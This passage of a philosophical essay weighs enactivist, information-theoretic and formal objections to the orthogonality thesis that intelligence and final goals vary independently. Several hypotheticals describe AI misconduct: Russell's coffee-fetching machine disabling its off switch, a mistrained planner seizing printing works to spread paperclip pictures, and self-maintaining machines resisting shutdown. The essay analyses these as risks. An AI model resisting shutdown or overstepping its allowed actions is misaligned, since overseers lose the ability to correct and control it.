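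Dennett thought such substitutions become harder as a system becomes more sophisticated. A thermostat's mechanism can work with many kinds of equipment, but an agent with many senses and abilities has so many links to its surroundings that few other environments would suit it, and it would probably notice a change. This gives (2) some support, since it suggests that the more capable a mechanism is, the less freely its goals can vary. But it applies only when a finished mechanism is given a new goal by changing what it is connected to. A designer who wants an equally capable agent with a different goal can change the mechanism as well, which is all the possibility reading requires. To rule that out, critics need to identify a relation to the world that every intelligent agent must have and that restricts what it can want. Many enactivists look for this relation in how living things depend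 on their surroundings to stay alive.

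## The enactive account of goals as grounded in self-maintenance

The philosopher Hans Jonas thought the founders of cybernetics had confused serving a purpose with having one. In "A Critique of Cybernetics" (1953), he argued that a homing torpedo only carries out the purpose of the people who fire it. Its detector controls its rudder, much as an animal's eyes guide its legs. But an animal chasing prey is also hungry, and nothing in the torpedo corresponds to hunger. Jonas traced hunger to metabolism. An animal has to keep replacing the matter in its body or it dies, whereas a torpedo can lie in a warehouse for years without needing anything.

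Enactivists have built a theory of goals on this contrast. They hold that a living thing has goals of its own because it must keep itself in existence, and that its surroundings are good or bad for it depending on whether they help or hinder this. This theory would give premise (1) a firmer basis than feedback did, since it explains why an organism has goals and a pendulum does not. It might also threaten orthogonality directly, because counting grains of sand does not help an agent stay in existence.

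### From Kant's tree to autopoiesis

Immanuel Kant had described organisms in similar terms in the *Critique of Judgment* (1790). In section 64 he calls a thing a natural purpose if it is both cause and effect of itself, and gives a tree as his example. A tree produces other trees of its species, and it grows by turning what it absorbs into its own material. Its parts also depend on one another, since the tree produces its leaves but would die if it kept losing them. Section 65 contrasts organisms with a watch, in which one wheel moves another but does not produce it. A damaged watch cannot repair itself, and its parts and their arrangement come from a watchmaker outside it.

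Kant thought that people have to judge organisms as if they had purposes, because nobody could understand how mechanical causes alone would produce even a blade of grass. He did not claim that organisms really have purposes, and he neither ruled out mechanism nor declared it to be the reality behind the appearances. In *Life after Kant*, Weber and Varela (2002) object to the usual reading among later biologists, on which an organism only seems to have purposes and is really a mechanism. They think that biology now allows a firmer answer than Kant's to whether organisms have purposes.

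Weber and Varela argue that natural selection explains apparent design, such as why a heron's beak suits fishing, but that Kant was mainly concerned with purposes internal to the organism, such as its striving to go on living. They ground these purposes in autopoiesis. In a bacterium, enzymes make the molecules of the cell membrane, and the membrane holds the enzymes together so they can keep working. *The Problem of Meaning* (2022), a paper on enactivism and artificial agents, describes such a system as a network in which each process enables at least one other and depends on at least one other. The network is precarious because each process would break down without the rest, so a bacterium, unlike a brick, lasts only while its processes continue.

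Weber and Varela conclude that organisms are subjects whose values come from what they must do to stay alive. This reverses the view Varela held with Maturana in the 1970s, so studying self-production does not always lead to this conclusion.

### A bacterium swimming towards sugar

Enactivists usually explain the step from self-production to goals with the example of a bacterium in water that has more sugar in one direction. The bacterium tumbles to face a more or less random direction, then swims. If the sugar concentration rises as it swims, it swims for longer before tumbling again. Its sensing and movement affect each other, and it gradually approaches the sugar without a map of its location.

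Evan Thompson, a philosopher who worked with Varela, points out that sucrose is food only in relation to a metabolism that can use it. A chemist could describe the molecule completely without mentioning nutrition. Enactivists call the bacterium's activity sense-making. The bacterium treats differences in its surroundings as better or worse, and they are better or worse because of what it needs to stay alive.

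Self-production alone seems too crude to ground goals. A bacterium either produces itself or has died, so by that standard a slowly starving bacterium does as well as a thriving one. Ezequiel Di Paolo raised this problem in "Autopoiesis, adaptivity, teleology, agency" (2005) and added a second requirement, adaptivity. Suppose a bacterium dies if its energy falls below 10 units. At 12 units, it is safe if its energy is rising but in danger if its energy is falling. An adaptive system responds differently to the two trends and acts to slow or reverse the dangerous one before it reaches the limit. Ashby's homeostat, by contrast, changed its settings only after an essential variable had passed its limit.

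This account explains how a bacterium can make mistakes, which is difficult for anyone who identifies goals by outcomes. Julius Adler reported in 1969 that *E. coli* swims towards some chemicals it cannot use as food. If its goals were whatever it tends to swim towards, these chemicals would be goals like any others. For an enactivist, swimming towards them is a mistake because they do nothing to keep the bacterium alive.

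On this account, goals are partly relational, as (1) requires, since sugar is good for the bacterium only because its metabolism can use it. But a bacterium moved to pure water still needs sugar, so the need itself seems to belong to the organism, much as fragility belongs to a vase. To support (2), enactivists rely mainly on the claim, which Heylighen also makes, that only a system with needs can tell what is relevant.

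The need to survive also limits an organism's goals less when survival is easy. A bacterium that swam away from sugar would soon starve in a pond, but it could flourish in a flask of rich broth that a technician keeps topped up, whichever way it swam.

### Scrambling what a system knows

Artemy Kolchinsky and David Wolpert proposed a way to measure what matters to a system in "Semantic information, autonomous agency and non-equilibrium statistical physics" (2018). Two things carry information about each other if their states are correlated, but most correlations make no difference to either. Kolchinsky and Wolpert count information as meaningful to a system to the extent that scrambling it would lower the system's viability, or ability to stay in existence. Scrambling removes the correlation but leaves each state as frequent as before. They measure viability by how low the system's entropy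 stays, roughly how well it avoids decaying into disorder. A simpler example of a viability measure is the system's chance of survival.

Suppose that sugar is equally likely to be on a bacterium's left or right, and that its internal state sends it the right way nine times out of ten. If it swims towards the sugar, it has a 0.9 chance of surviving the next hour, and if it swims away, it has a 0.2 chance. Its overall chance of survival is

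0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.83.

After scrambling, it goes the right way only half the time, so its chance falls to

0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.55.

The information therefore has a value of 0.28 for the bacterium. If the bacterium's internal state were also correlated with the colour of the laboratory's curtains, scrambling that correlation would not harm it.

This measure makes the enactive idea precise, and it distinguishes information that a system depends on from mere correlation. But the calculation compares viability before and after scrambling, and it could compare another quantity instead, such as how many paperclips a machine makes before and after its information about steel prices is scrambled. If technicians keep the machine running whatever it does, scrambling that information would not affect its viability, but the machine would still need the information to buy steel sensibly.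 The viability measure identifies what a system needs to know to keep existing, but does not show whether the system could use its knowledge for anything else.

### From survival to habits

Survival also seems too narrow to explain what people do. Someone who lights a cigarette every morning with her coffee is pursuing a goal, but smoking does not help keep her alive. Barandiaran and Rama therefore extend the enactive account from metabolism to habits. They compare a habit to a riverbed, which channels the water while the water deepens it. Similarly, each morning's cigarette makes the next one more likely.

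On the enactive account, a single habit is more like a parasite than a person. But habits come to support one another and form a web that has to maintain itself, much as a cell does. An action can then be good or bad for the web, regardless of its effect on the body. Barandiaran and Rama describe a goal as a constraint on other constraints. For example, a woman who wants coffee can reach for the cup with either hand or ask a friend to pass it, and the goal governs which of these patterns of movement she uses and when she stops. Her behaviour counts as goal-directed only if she begins it in relation to the goal, adjusts it when something gets in the way, and finishes appropriately when she succeeds or gives up.

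Barandiaran and Rama apply this to a well-known mistake that babies make. A baby who has repeatedly found a toy in one hiding place will often reach there again after watching someone hide it in another. They explain this as a failure of coordination among the baby's own goals and patterns of movement. They can therefore call the reach an error without claiming that it endangers the baby's survival.

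In a 2000 paper, Di Paolo had already explored how behaviour might depend on a system keeping itself stable. He simulated a wheeled robot with two light sensors and a small neural network, in which a neuron's connections changed only while its activity was outside certain limits. He used artificial evolution to select robots that approached lights while keeping their neurons within these limits. When he then swapped the left and right sensors, the robots moved away from lights, but after a long period some of them approached lights again, although none had met swapped sensors during evolution. People who wear goggles that turn their view upside down also learn to get about again.

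The experiment illustrates how a goal might survive a change in the connections that used to serve it. But the robots' stability depended on approaching lights only because Di Paolo had selected for both together. He could instead have selected robots whose neurons were stable when they avoided light.

Extending the account to habits therefore makes it truer to human life but weakens it as an objection to orthogonality. If a web of habits can include ones that harm the body, it is hard to see why the web could not centre on paperclips. An old watchmaker's habits may centre on watches almost as much, and nobody thinks this limits how intelligent he can be.

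### Survival as the only final goal

The most direct enactive argument against Bostrom stays with survival. Bruiger (2021), in *The Value Alignment Problem*, argues roughly as follows:

- A true agent is autopoietic, so it produces, maintains and defines itself.
- The only final goal of such an agent is its own existence.
- Any other system has no goals of its own and only carries out those of its programmers.
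- Therefore no system combines intelligence with an arbitrary final goal of its own.

Bruiger does not need (2), because he holds that every agent has the same final goal, however intelligent it is. If he were right, the possibility reading would be false.

His argument also reverses Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis, which treats survival as a means. The computer scientist Stuart Russell illustrates that thesis with a machine whose objective is to fetch coffee. The machine has a reason to disable its off switch, since it cannot fetch coffee once it is switched off. Bruiger objects that a machine that is not an agent has no concept of its own existence, so it would protect itself only if someone had also instructed it to let nothing obstruct its task.

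A capable planner would not need that instruction. If it predicts each plan's outcome and chooses the plan most likely to deliver the coffee, it will reject one in which someone switches it off on the way, just as it will reject one in which it drops the cup. It can do this without caring about itself, as long as its model of the world includes the switch.

Bruiger's argument begins by reserving the word "agent" for systems that produce themselves, which can look like a definition chosen to produce the result. Bostrom uses the word for any system that plans and acts. He can respond to Bruiger's restriction by calling the other systems planners and claiming that a planner of more or less any intelligence could have more or less any goal. Bruiger's reason for the restriction is that organisms are the only true agents we know. This doesn't show that only organisms can be agents, since organisms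 were also the only known chess players until machines that could play were built in the twentieth century.

Enactivists did not develop this idea of agency to refute Bostrom. It answers Bedau's question about who benefits when a system reaches its goal, and it explains why people don't feel sorry for a broken thermostat. But Bostrom's thesis is about systems that steer the world towards some outcome, and a system might do that without having interests of its own.

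We can test the claim about programmers' goals with an imaginary planner that runs on a company's servers, where technicians repair whatever breaks. It has no stake in its own survival. Its makers wanted it to produce good paperclips, but because of a mistake in its training it tries to maximise the number of things a camera classifies as paperclips. It takes over printing works and covers the country with pictures of paperclips. Its makers did not want this, and on Bruiger's account the planner has no goals of its own, so the goal that best explains its behaviour belongs to nobody. The agent in the CoinRun experiment also pursued something its designers had not intended, though with less serious results.

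Bruiger recognizes the difficulty. He calls the matter "tricky" when nobody knows a system's program, as with a neural network, and he leaves open when a program might acquire an objective that its programmers did not give it. He also concedes that Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, could cause a catastrophe if someone ordered it to improve its chess by taking over the internet, but he adds that the insane decision would be a human one. That may settle who is to blame, but it would not reduce the harm. His claim that a tool's intelligence belongs to its programmers is also hard to reconcile with Deep Blue, whose programmers could not have beaten Kasparov themselves.

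### The hunger striker

The claim that an agent's only final goal is its own existence is hardest to defend for humans. A woman on hunger strike may be ready to die to get other prisoners better treatment, and may plan her campaign brilliantly. Bruiger admits that humans pursue goals that seem independent of their survival and sometimes contrary to it. He thinks this gives the misleading impression that people could adopt any goal, when bodily needs still strongly influence them. He is probably right about most people, but bodily needs can strongly influence what people pursue without survival being their only final goal.

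Enactivists can point out that the striker would never have cared about prisoners if her body had not kept itself alive until then. But the same is true of everything she has ever done. It shows that her goal depends causally on her metabolism, but leaves open whether caring about the prisoners partly consists in maintaining that metabolism.

A better reply uses the extension to habits. Perhaps the striker is preserving herself as a loyal comrade, an identity she would lose by eating. This may describe her motives well, but it gives up the restriction Bruiger needs. If the self an agent preserves can require the death of her body, it can be built around almost any commitment, including one to paperclips.

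The problem also arises for creatures without political convictions. In many species of octopus, the mother stops eating while she guards her eggs and dies at about the time they hatch. Bruiger says reproduction need not count as a separate goal, because it is simply a condition for metabolism to continue. But the metabolism that continues is that of her young. If the octopus's goal is for life to continue in some form, then her goal is no longer her own existence.

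In *Open Ended Intelligence*, David Weinbaum and Viktoras Veitas avoid giving every agent the same built-in goal. They criticise the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's definition of intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Weinbaum and Veitas think that much of what should count as intelligence happens before an agent has definite goals, while a boundary between agent and environment is still forming and some problems are coming to matter more than others. They also argue that no goal could be completely general, because any course of action that serves some goals will frustrate others, so having a goal means having a particular perspective. Agents may acquire such a perspective gradually. For example, two agents may meet without knowing each other's goals and work out what they each want as they interact.

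Goals can form along with the agent that has them. A student who joins a band for something to do may find after a year that she wants to pursue music, even if none of her earlier goals determined this. But forming in this way does not limit what goals can turn out to be. If anything, the openness that Weinbaum and Veitas describe favours orthogonality, since a process with no fixed outcome could produce very different goals.

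### The candle flame

All this assumes that self-maintenance gives at least a bacterium a goal. Villalobos and Ward (2015), in *Living Systems*, doubt that enactivists have shown even that. They compare enactivism with the work of Maturana, who accepted the same facts about how organisms produce themselves but still denied that purposes are part of organisms.

One enactivist argument is that living things determine what they do, whereas people control a cash machine from outside. But Maturana thought that every physical system determines its own responses. For example, pressing a button on a tape recorder triggers the music, but what happens next depends on how the recorder works. If this counts as self-determination, then tape recorders have it as well as cells.

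Another argument starts from the loop between the bacterium's sensing and its movement. Villalobos and Ward answer that a loop, unlike an arrow, does not point at anything. An observer may describe the loop as pointing at the sugar, because the observer is in the environment and naturally notices what happens there, but nothing in the loop itself makes the sugar the part at which the rest is aimed.

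Enactivists also stress that a bacterium responds selectively to its surroundings. But a candle flame is selective too, since it needs oxygen and makes no use of argon. The flame and the gases around it also affect each other, yet nobody concludes that the flame values oxygen or is trying to stay alight. Villalobos and Ward allow that circular organisation and selective responses might create a purpose together, although neither does so alone, but they think enactivists still have to explain why.

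Enactivist writings suggest two replies. One is that the flame does not produce what it depends on, such as its wick and wax. Barandiaran and Rama distinguish simple structures that persist by using energy, such as vortices, from living systems that make their own components. The other reply appeals to adaptivity, which Villalobos and Ward mention but do not discuss. A flame running out of oxygen burns lower and goes out without doing anything to find more. *The Problem of Meaning* holds that an adaptive organism changes its own relation to its environment, which makes the loop between them asymmetrical. The bacterium adjusts its swimming to the sugar without the sugar adjusting to it.

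Adaptivity separates the bacterium from the flame, but enactivists still have to decide whether regulation is enough for a goal. If it is, a robot vacuum cleaner that returns to its dock when its battery runs low has a goal, although it makes none of its own parts. A machine that regulates its output of paperclips could then have that output as its goal. If self-production is also necessary, enactivists have to explain what it adds. They can say that it makes failure bad for the system. This seems right about the kind of badness Jonas had in mind, but a system could pursue a goal without being worse off when it failed.

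Enactivists who follow Jonas also argue that people know from their own lives what it is like to have something at stake, and since other organisms are alive too, it would be arbitrary to assume that they are completely different. Villalobos and Ward accept that the enactive view might be justified on grounds other than the ones they criticise. But the comparison with people is much more convincing for dogs than for bacteria, and it gives a reason to believe that living things have goals but no reason to believe that other things lack them.

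### Machines with something to lose

Some researchers accept that agency requires a stake in one's own existence and ask how to give machines such a stake. In *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence*, Rafiee and Sutton (2026) distinguish whether a system evaluates its own behaviour from where its standards come from. A control system continually checks how far it is from a target, and a reinforcement learner can also judge an action by its later consequences. In both cases, people normally supply the standard, as a target or a reward function. Some systems generate part of their own reward, for instance when their predictions improve, but Rafiee and Sutton think these still lack full autonomy in the enactive sense.

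They leave open what self-maintenance would mean for a machine, and suggest that it might concern the battery, the hardware or the skills the machine has learned. A machine that protected its skills might let someone replace its whole body, while one that protected its hardware might refuse. An engineer who could choose what the machine maintains would still be choosing its goal.

*The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues, 2025) makes a more detailed proposal that artificial agents should be vulnerable and mortal. Agents are vulnerable if events in the environment can damage their sensors, their movements or their process for choosing actions. In a simulation, for example, a robot's eyesight might get worse as its energy runs down. Agents are mortal if they can enter states from which they can never act again.

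To stay out of such states, the agents would try to preserve their empowerment, a measure of how much their actions can affect what happens later. In a world without chance, a robot that can reach four different places has an empowerment of log₂ 4 = 2 bits. Its empowerment falls to log₂ 2 = 1 bit if a landslide blocks two of the routes, and to log₂ 1 = 0 if the robot stops working. Because death brings empowerment to zero, an agent that wants to keep its options open has a reason to stay alive.

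Christov-Moore and colleagues expect vulnerable agents to cope better with unfamiliar situations, because they would need good models of how their bodies and surroundings might change. They cite work in which agents that used their internal bodily states to select a policy did better than standard designs, especially in complex environments. This gives (2) some support by connecting needs with competence. But the cited work compares a few designs on particular tasks, so it bears on the likelihood reading and perhaps on the strong one. An agent without needs might be harder to build but still possible.

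They also expect such agents to care about others. An agent that depends on its neighbours has a reason to keep them capable, and it may come to treat reliable partners almost as parts of itself. The first reason is instrumental, like the concern for the environment that Morari described, and it disappears if the neighbours stop being useful. The second would go further, but the experiments they cite suggest that vulnerability alone does not produce it. In one, two simulated agents both had to keep their internal states in balance to survive. An agent that could only observe its partner's condition did not help it, but an agent whose own drive also responded to the partner's imbalance did. In another, an agent gave up some freedom of movement so that a simulated pet could move more, but the researchers had included the pet's states among those whose variety the agent was trying to increase.

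The helpful and the indifferent agents in the first experiment were equally mortal. They differed in what the designers had included in their drives, as a defender of orthogonality would expect.

Christov-Moore and colleagues acknowledge that a machine with a drive to persist might resist being switched off, but they suspect that a machine that could reshape the world and needed nothing from it would be more dangerous. The danger from the first kind of machine would depend largely on what it needed. If it had to keep its processors cool and its circuits free of rust, it would have a stake in its environment, but the environment that suited it best might be one without rain.

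## Whether intelligence can be specified without a goal

Enactivists link intelligence to goals through the needs of a living body. Other critics argue that intelligence itself requires goals, because an intelligent agent has to be good at achieving something and cannot make sense of its surroundings unless some things matter to it more than others. If they are right, premise (2), that the relations behind an agent's goals also limit its intelligence, might hold even for a program with no body to maintain.

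### Measuring intelligence by reward

The best-known mathematical definition of intelligence mentions goals explicitly. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, turn their informal definition, an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, into a formula. At each step the agent acts, and the environment sends back an observation and a numerical reward. The agent's score in one environment is the total reward it can expect there, which in the environments they consider never exceeds 1. They then combine its scores in all the environments that a computer could simulate:

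Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ).

Here π is the agent, μ is an environment, and V(π, μ) is the expected total reward. K(μ), the environment's complexity, is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so simple environments count most. Deep Blue gets a very low score because it can only play chess.

Legg and Hutter considered building a goal into each agent, but rejected this because it would limit the agent to one goal. Instead, they give every agent the fixed goal of getting reward and let the environment determine what earns it. They allow that an agent without any objective might be intelligent in some abstract sense, but point out that nobody could observe this intelligence and that it would make no practical difference.

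This formula gives odd results for agents that want something other than reward. For example, two environments with programs of one and two bits (unrealistically short) have weights of 1/2 and 1/4. The first is a maze with gold at one exit and paperclips at the other. The second is a cabinet with a gold drawer and a paperclip drawer, each opened by a code that an agent can work out from clues. Gold gives a reward of 1 and paperclips give none. A random agent finds the gold exit half the time and guesses the gold drawer's code one time in ten.

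| Agent | Maze | Cabinet | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants gold | 1 | 1 | 1/2 + 1/4 = 0.75 |
| Wants paperclips | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Acts at random | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.25 + 0.025 = 0.275 |

The paperclip seeker solves puzzles as hard as the gold seeker's, yet it scores lower than the random agent. It would do better in the full sum, because some environments reward paperclips, but it would still lose points wherever the reward was for something else. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) describes a more extreme case, an agent that tries to minimize its reward. This agent gets the lowest possible score, although scoring that low is as hard as getting the highest.

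By "level of intelligence", Bostrom means skill at prediction and planning, and the paperclip seeker has as much of this skill as the gold seeker. If he meant this score instead, the orthogonality thesis would be false, because an agent that did not care about reward could not reach the top. The paperclip seeker's level has to mean what it could achieve if it wanted to. A critic may object that "if it wanted to" assumes what the thesis is supposed to show, that the agent could want something else and otherwise stay the same.

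An examiner can avoid this assumption by leaving a paperclip seeker's final goal unchanged and offering it a thousand paperclips for every piece of gold. The agent will then pursue gold as an instrumental goal. This would not work with every agent, since one that only wanted to be left alone would be hard to reward. But it gives a clear meaning to the claim that agents with different final goals can be equally capable.

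The formula also depends on the programming language used to measure program length. Legg and Hutter specify the language by choosing a reference machine, an idealised computer that runs the programs. They note that changing the machine changes every complexity by at most a constant, because one machine can simulate another. But complexity is an exponent in the formula, so a ten-bit change makes an environment's weight about a thousand times larger or smaller.

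Leike and Hutter show how much the choice of weights can affect an agent's intelligence score. They imagine an environment in which the agent's first action leads either to "heaven", where it always gets the maximum reward, or to "hell", where it never gets any. If this environment has 0.999 of the total weight, an agent that chooses heaven scores above 0.999 and one that chooses hell scores below 0.001, however well either does in other environments. They also prove that any computable behaviour, even doing nothing, scores close to the maximum under some choice of weights. They consider such choices unnatural, but know of no satisfactory way to say which universal Turing machines, and therefore which weights, are natural.

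*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports relating intelligence to performance in many environments, but rejects weighting those environments by Occam's razor, which favours the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence. No computer can calculate the score exactly, and Legg and Veness (2011) concede in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* that building a usable test from it is not straightforward.

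Critics can therefore fairly say that nobody can rank agents by intelligence without deciding which tasks count and how much. But the examiner makes this decision. A school that gives more marks for Latin than for physics may change who comes top without changing what any pupil wants. Measuring intelligence requires some goals, but they need not be the agent's own final goals, so the measure gives (2) little support.

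### Relevance and the size of the search

Heylighen argues that an agent needs values because it has far too many options to consider them all. For chess he assumes about 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns, which gives

30^60 ≈ 4 × 10^88

possible sequences, more than the number of particles in the universe. A 500-word answer that draws on a vocabulary of 10,000 words has 10^2000 possible versions, and the world outside has no limit at all. An agent that first built a neutral model of everything, and then worked out every consequence of every action, would never get round to acting. Philosophers and computer scientists call this difficulty the frame problem.

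Rules of thumb reduce the search, but most apply to only one kind of problem. The only general method Heylighen recognises is hill-climbing, in which an agent repeatedly takes whichever next step looks like an improvement. To do this, the agent must be able to judge each step as well as the final result. He thinks that evolution gave animals many such judgements, for example that bitter food is bad, and that animals use them to pick out what is relevant.

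Jaeger and colleagues go further in *Naturalizing Relevance Realization* (2024), arguing that no algorithm can solve the problem of relevance in general. An algorithm needs a well-defined problem, and turning a messy situation into one already requires judging what is relevant. They think organisms can make this judgment because of the way they maintain themselves and adapt.

Game-playing programs are a good test of Heylighen's version. DeepMind's AlphaZero, announced in 2017, began with the rules of chess and no strategy. It played against itself, and its only reward was the final result, scored as 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. It used these games to train a neural network to predict the result from positions during play and to suggest which moves were worth examining. It then examined about 60,000 positions a second, roughly a thousandth as many as Stockfish, the leading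 conventional program. In a 1,000-game match against Stockfish, it won 155 games and lost 6.

AlphaZero started with no values for knights or exposed kings, and derived the judgements that hill-climbing needs from a single crude goal. If DeepMind had rewarded the program for losing instead of winning, it would presumably have learned to treat an exposed king as an asset. Heylighen is right that relevance depends on what an agent values, but each of these goals would provide its own standard of relevance. To support (2), he would need to show that a wide class of goals cannot do this. Trial and error cannot teach an agent to pursue a reward so rare that the agent never encounters it, but an agent that already understood the world could plan for it.

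Jaeger and colleagues could answer that chess is a well-defined problem from the start. Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon (2025) point out in *Goals and the Structure of Experience* that designers usually give a chess program the positions of the pieces, whose turn it is and whether the king or a rook has moved. The designers have then already decided what is relevant. MuZero, a later DeepMind program, wasn't given the position that each move would lead to, and it had to learn its own way of summarising positions. But it still received the board and a list of legal moves, so the success of these programs doesn't show that an algorithm could cope in the same way with a city or a forest.

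Heylighen thinks that large language models have avoided the frame problem in a much messier domain. A model picks one word (or part of a word) at a time, according to how probable each is given the text so far, rather than listing and scoring all possible answers. A mechanism called attention gives more weight to the earlier words that matter most. People mostly write what their readers will find acceptable, so he expects probable continuations to be acceptable too. A model completing the sentence "Killing innocent people is" will choose something like "evil". If someone asks it to design a system to maximise paperclip production, it may suggest new materials, but he puts the probability that it will suggest human flesh at zero. He concludes that the orthogonality thesis does not apply to language models.

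Zero is too low, because a novelist might ask for that plan for a villain, and a model that predicts text well should be able to write it. To predict what murderers, nurses and tax inspectors will say, the model has to represent what each of them would find relevant. The ability that Heylighen describes therefore covers many sets of values, and if a prompt or further training can select one of them, it can probably select another. Which values language models tend to have in practice is an empirical question that bears on the likelihood reading.

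Heylighen also argues that forcing a model to maximise one quantity would bring back the frame problem. To remove every possible obstacle to making paperclips, it would have to consider termites, nesting birds and meteorites, as well as how its remedies affect one another, since replacing wood with metal gets rid of the termites but brings rust. This is a good objection to a perfect maximiser, but the orthogonality thesis covers more or less any level of intelligence. A factory owner who cares only about profit deals with just the obstacles she has learned from experience to expect, and a machine with one final goal could do the same.

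He adds that many competing values make animals adaptable, because fear can take over from hunger when a twig cracks. But an agent that wanted only paperclips would also have a reason to notice the twig, since being eaten would stop it from making more. It may well be easier to build an agent with many separate drives than one that works out everything from a single goal. If so, the possibility reading would be unaffected, but that would count against the likelihood reading and perhaps the strong reading, which says that a goal adds no difficulty beyond working out how to achieve it.

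### States that depend on goals

MuZero learned to summarize positions by predicting results and good moves, so what it kept in its summaries depended on what counted as winning. Amir and colleagues propose that something similar is true of minds in general. In ordinary reinforcement learning, one part of the model describes the agent's situation and a separate part rates it. They suggest instead that an agent's goal determines which situations it treats as the same. They take the idea from Dharmakīrti, a Buddhist philosopher of about the seventh century, who held that people group things under a concept because the things serve the same purpose. A thirsty person may count very different objects as cups because she can drink from all of them.

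In the formal version, an experience is a sequence of observations and actions, and a goal ranks probability distributions over experiences. Distributions that a goal ranks equally belong to the same state. For example, if someone walking to a park only wants to get there, all the routes belong to the same state. If she also wants coffee, the routes that pass a café form a separate state. If some routes are muddy and she wants to avoid mud instead of getting coffee, the routes divide differently.

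| Route | On the way | State if she wants coffee | State if she wants dry shoes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Café and mud | Coffee | Wet |
| 2 | Café, no mud | Coffee | Dry |
| 3 | Mud, no café | No coffee | Wet |
| 4 | Neither | No coffee | Dry |

Routes 1 and 2 are the same to someone who only wants coffee, but different to someone who only wants dry shoes.

This proposal gives (2) some support, because an agent thinks with its representations, and bad ones would make it less intelligent. But the walker can sort the routes only if she already knows where the café and the mud are. Amir and colleagues assume that the agent has a fixed model of its environment and leave aside how it acquires one. In their theory, this model does not depend on the agent's goal, so the walker could use it to sort the routes again if she wanted something else. Their definition also accepts any ranking as a goal,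 including one by number of paperclips.

An agent's intelligence depends more on its goal if the agent saves memory by forgetting whatever the goal doesn't require. A walker who only noticed cafés would have trouble keeping her shoes dry if she later wanted to. An agent that wanted only to count sand might ignore nearly everything else and end up with little general intelligence. But if it had to deal with storms, rivals and its own maintenance, it would need to understand a great deal for instrumental reasons. A narrow goal leads to narrow knowledge only in an environment where little else affects the goal.

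Amir and colleagues also suggest that agents should choose goals that match their abilities. Early in a game of chess, most players cannot plan as far as checkmate, so aiming to develop their pieces and control the centre is more useful. Amir and colleagues describe an algorithm that adds intermediate outcomes when an agent cannot reach a desired outcome through small enough changes in its behaviour. This connects goals with ability, but the goals are instrumental, since a player who tries to control the centre still wants to win.

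### Values that shift with intelligence

Some critics reject orthogonality in favour of a view they call obliqueness, which holds that agents' values tend to change as the agents become more intelligent, but not towards the same values. These critics accept that intelligent agents could have many different values. They mainly dispute the strong reading of orthogonality, and they concentrate on agents with limited time and memory, which include all real agents.

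Unlike the ideal agent of decision theory, no real agent can calculate the best action exactly in a complicated world. Supporters of obliqueness therefore think that defenders of orthogonality cannot just assume that beliefs and goals are separate parts. They expect simple agents to have muddled preferences, which greater intelligence would tidy up. Suppose that someone prefers tea to coffee, coffee to cocoa, and cocoa to tea, and will pay a penny for each exchange. If she starts with tea, a trader can sell her cocoa, then coffee, then tea again, leaving her with her original drink and three pennies less. A highly intelligent agent would probably avoid this.

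If so, a highly intelligent agent can't easily have very inconsistent preferences, but this restricts the form of its preferences, not what they are about. An agent that always prefers more paperclips to fewer is consistent.

Another argument for obliqueness is that beliefs and values can compensate for each other. Imagine two managers deciding how to protect a factory. One thinks that a flood is as likely as dry weather, and she cares equally about what happens in each case. The other thinks that a flood is twice as likely as dry weather, but he cares half as much about what happens in a flood. If 10 stands for full concern, the weights that they give to the two cases are

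| Manager | Flood | Dry weather |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1/2 × 10 = 5 | 1/2 × 10 = 5 |
| Second | 2/3 × 5 = 10/3 | 1/3 × 10 = 10/3 |

Both managers give the two cases equal weight, so they make the same decisions. New evidence would change their odds by the same factor, so they would still agree. Supporters of obliqueness infer that because beliefs depend on intelligence, values probably do too. This inference is weak because, although the example shows, as Armstrong and Mindermann's planners did, that behaviour doesn't determine an agent's goals, an agent can still have one set of beliefs and not the other. If floods came as often as dry weather in many similar cases, the first manager's beliefs would be more accurate than the second's.

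A better argument comes from mathematics, where an agent with limited time has to guess whether many statements are true before it can prove them. In 2016, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies AI alignment, described a method called logical induction, which assigns probabilities to mathematical statements through a kind of betting market among programs. These probabilities become more consistent with one another over time. But for some statements that can be neither proved nor refuted from the axioms, they settle on values that depend on how the market was set up. Two systems can therefore revise their beliefs in an orderly way and still end up disagreeing.

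Supporters of obliqueness suspect that the values of real agents behave similarly. If a goal depended on a statement that the axioms did not settle, an agent could keep changing its idea of what to aim for as it thought, without ever reaching a proof that settled the matter. But few goals seem to depend on such statements. An agent can find out whether there is a paperclip in a box without resolving one. When a goal has a definite answer, an agent that revises its estimate of that answer is learning what would satisfy the goal, which it could do without changing the goal.

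People's values can change when they think. Some readers of the philosopher Peter Singer have become convinced that they should help distant strangers as readily as they would help a child drowning in front of them. They noticed that the two cases were alike and changed what they cared about to match. This is hard to describe as merely learning a fact about how to get what they already wanted. But beliefs and values are closely mixed in human brains, so this does not show that the same must happen in every intelligent machine.

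In one version of the strong reading, a program for an intelligent agent with a given goal need not be much longer than a program for the intelligence plus a description of the goal. Critics reply that some goals take less code because they use concepts the agent needs anyway. This is probably true, but it shortens the programs for some goals without lengthening the program for any other, as long as some design can use a goal that a programmer has written out in full. This difference in length matters more to the likelihood reading if training tends to find shorter programs first.

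### Goals as signs

Another critique comes from semiotics, the study of signs. On this view, a goal is a sign in the agent's mind, and signs get their meaning from their relations to other signs. When an agent learns more, these relations change, so the meaning of its goal changes too. For example, a simple program that learns to find yellow cheese in a video game maze represents the cheese as a certain shape and colour. A superintelligent program knows that the maze is part of a game, that the cheese is a digital object, and that it might get the cheese back by persuading someone to restart the game. According to the critique, the second program has a different and more complex goal, so a very intelligent agent cannot have a very simple one.

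One reply is that an outside observer can use the same description for both programs. Both want the yellow cheese, but one understands better what it is, just as a child and a goldsmith may look for the same lost ring although the goldsmith knows much more about it. The observer must assume something about what counts as wanting the cheese, but every attribution of a goal requires such assumptions. People who worry about what a machine will do need its goal described in their own terms, and how complicated the goal is in the machine's terms matters less.

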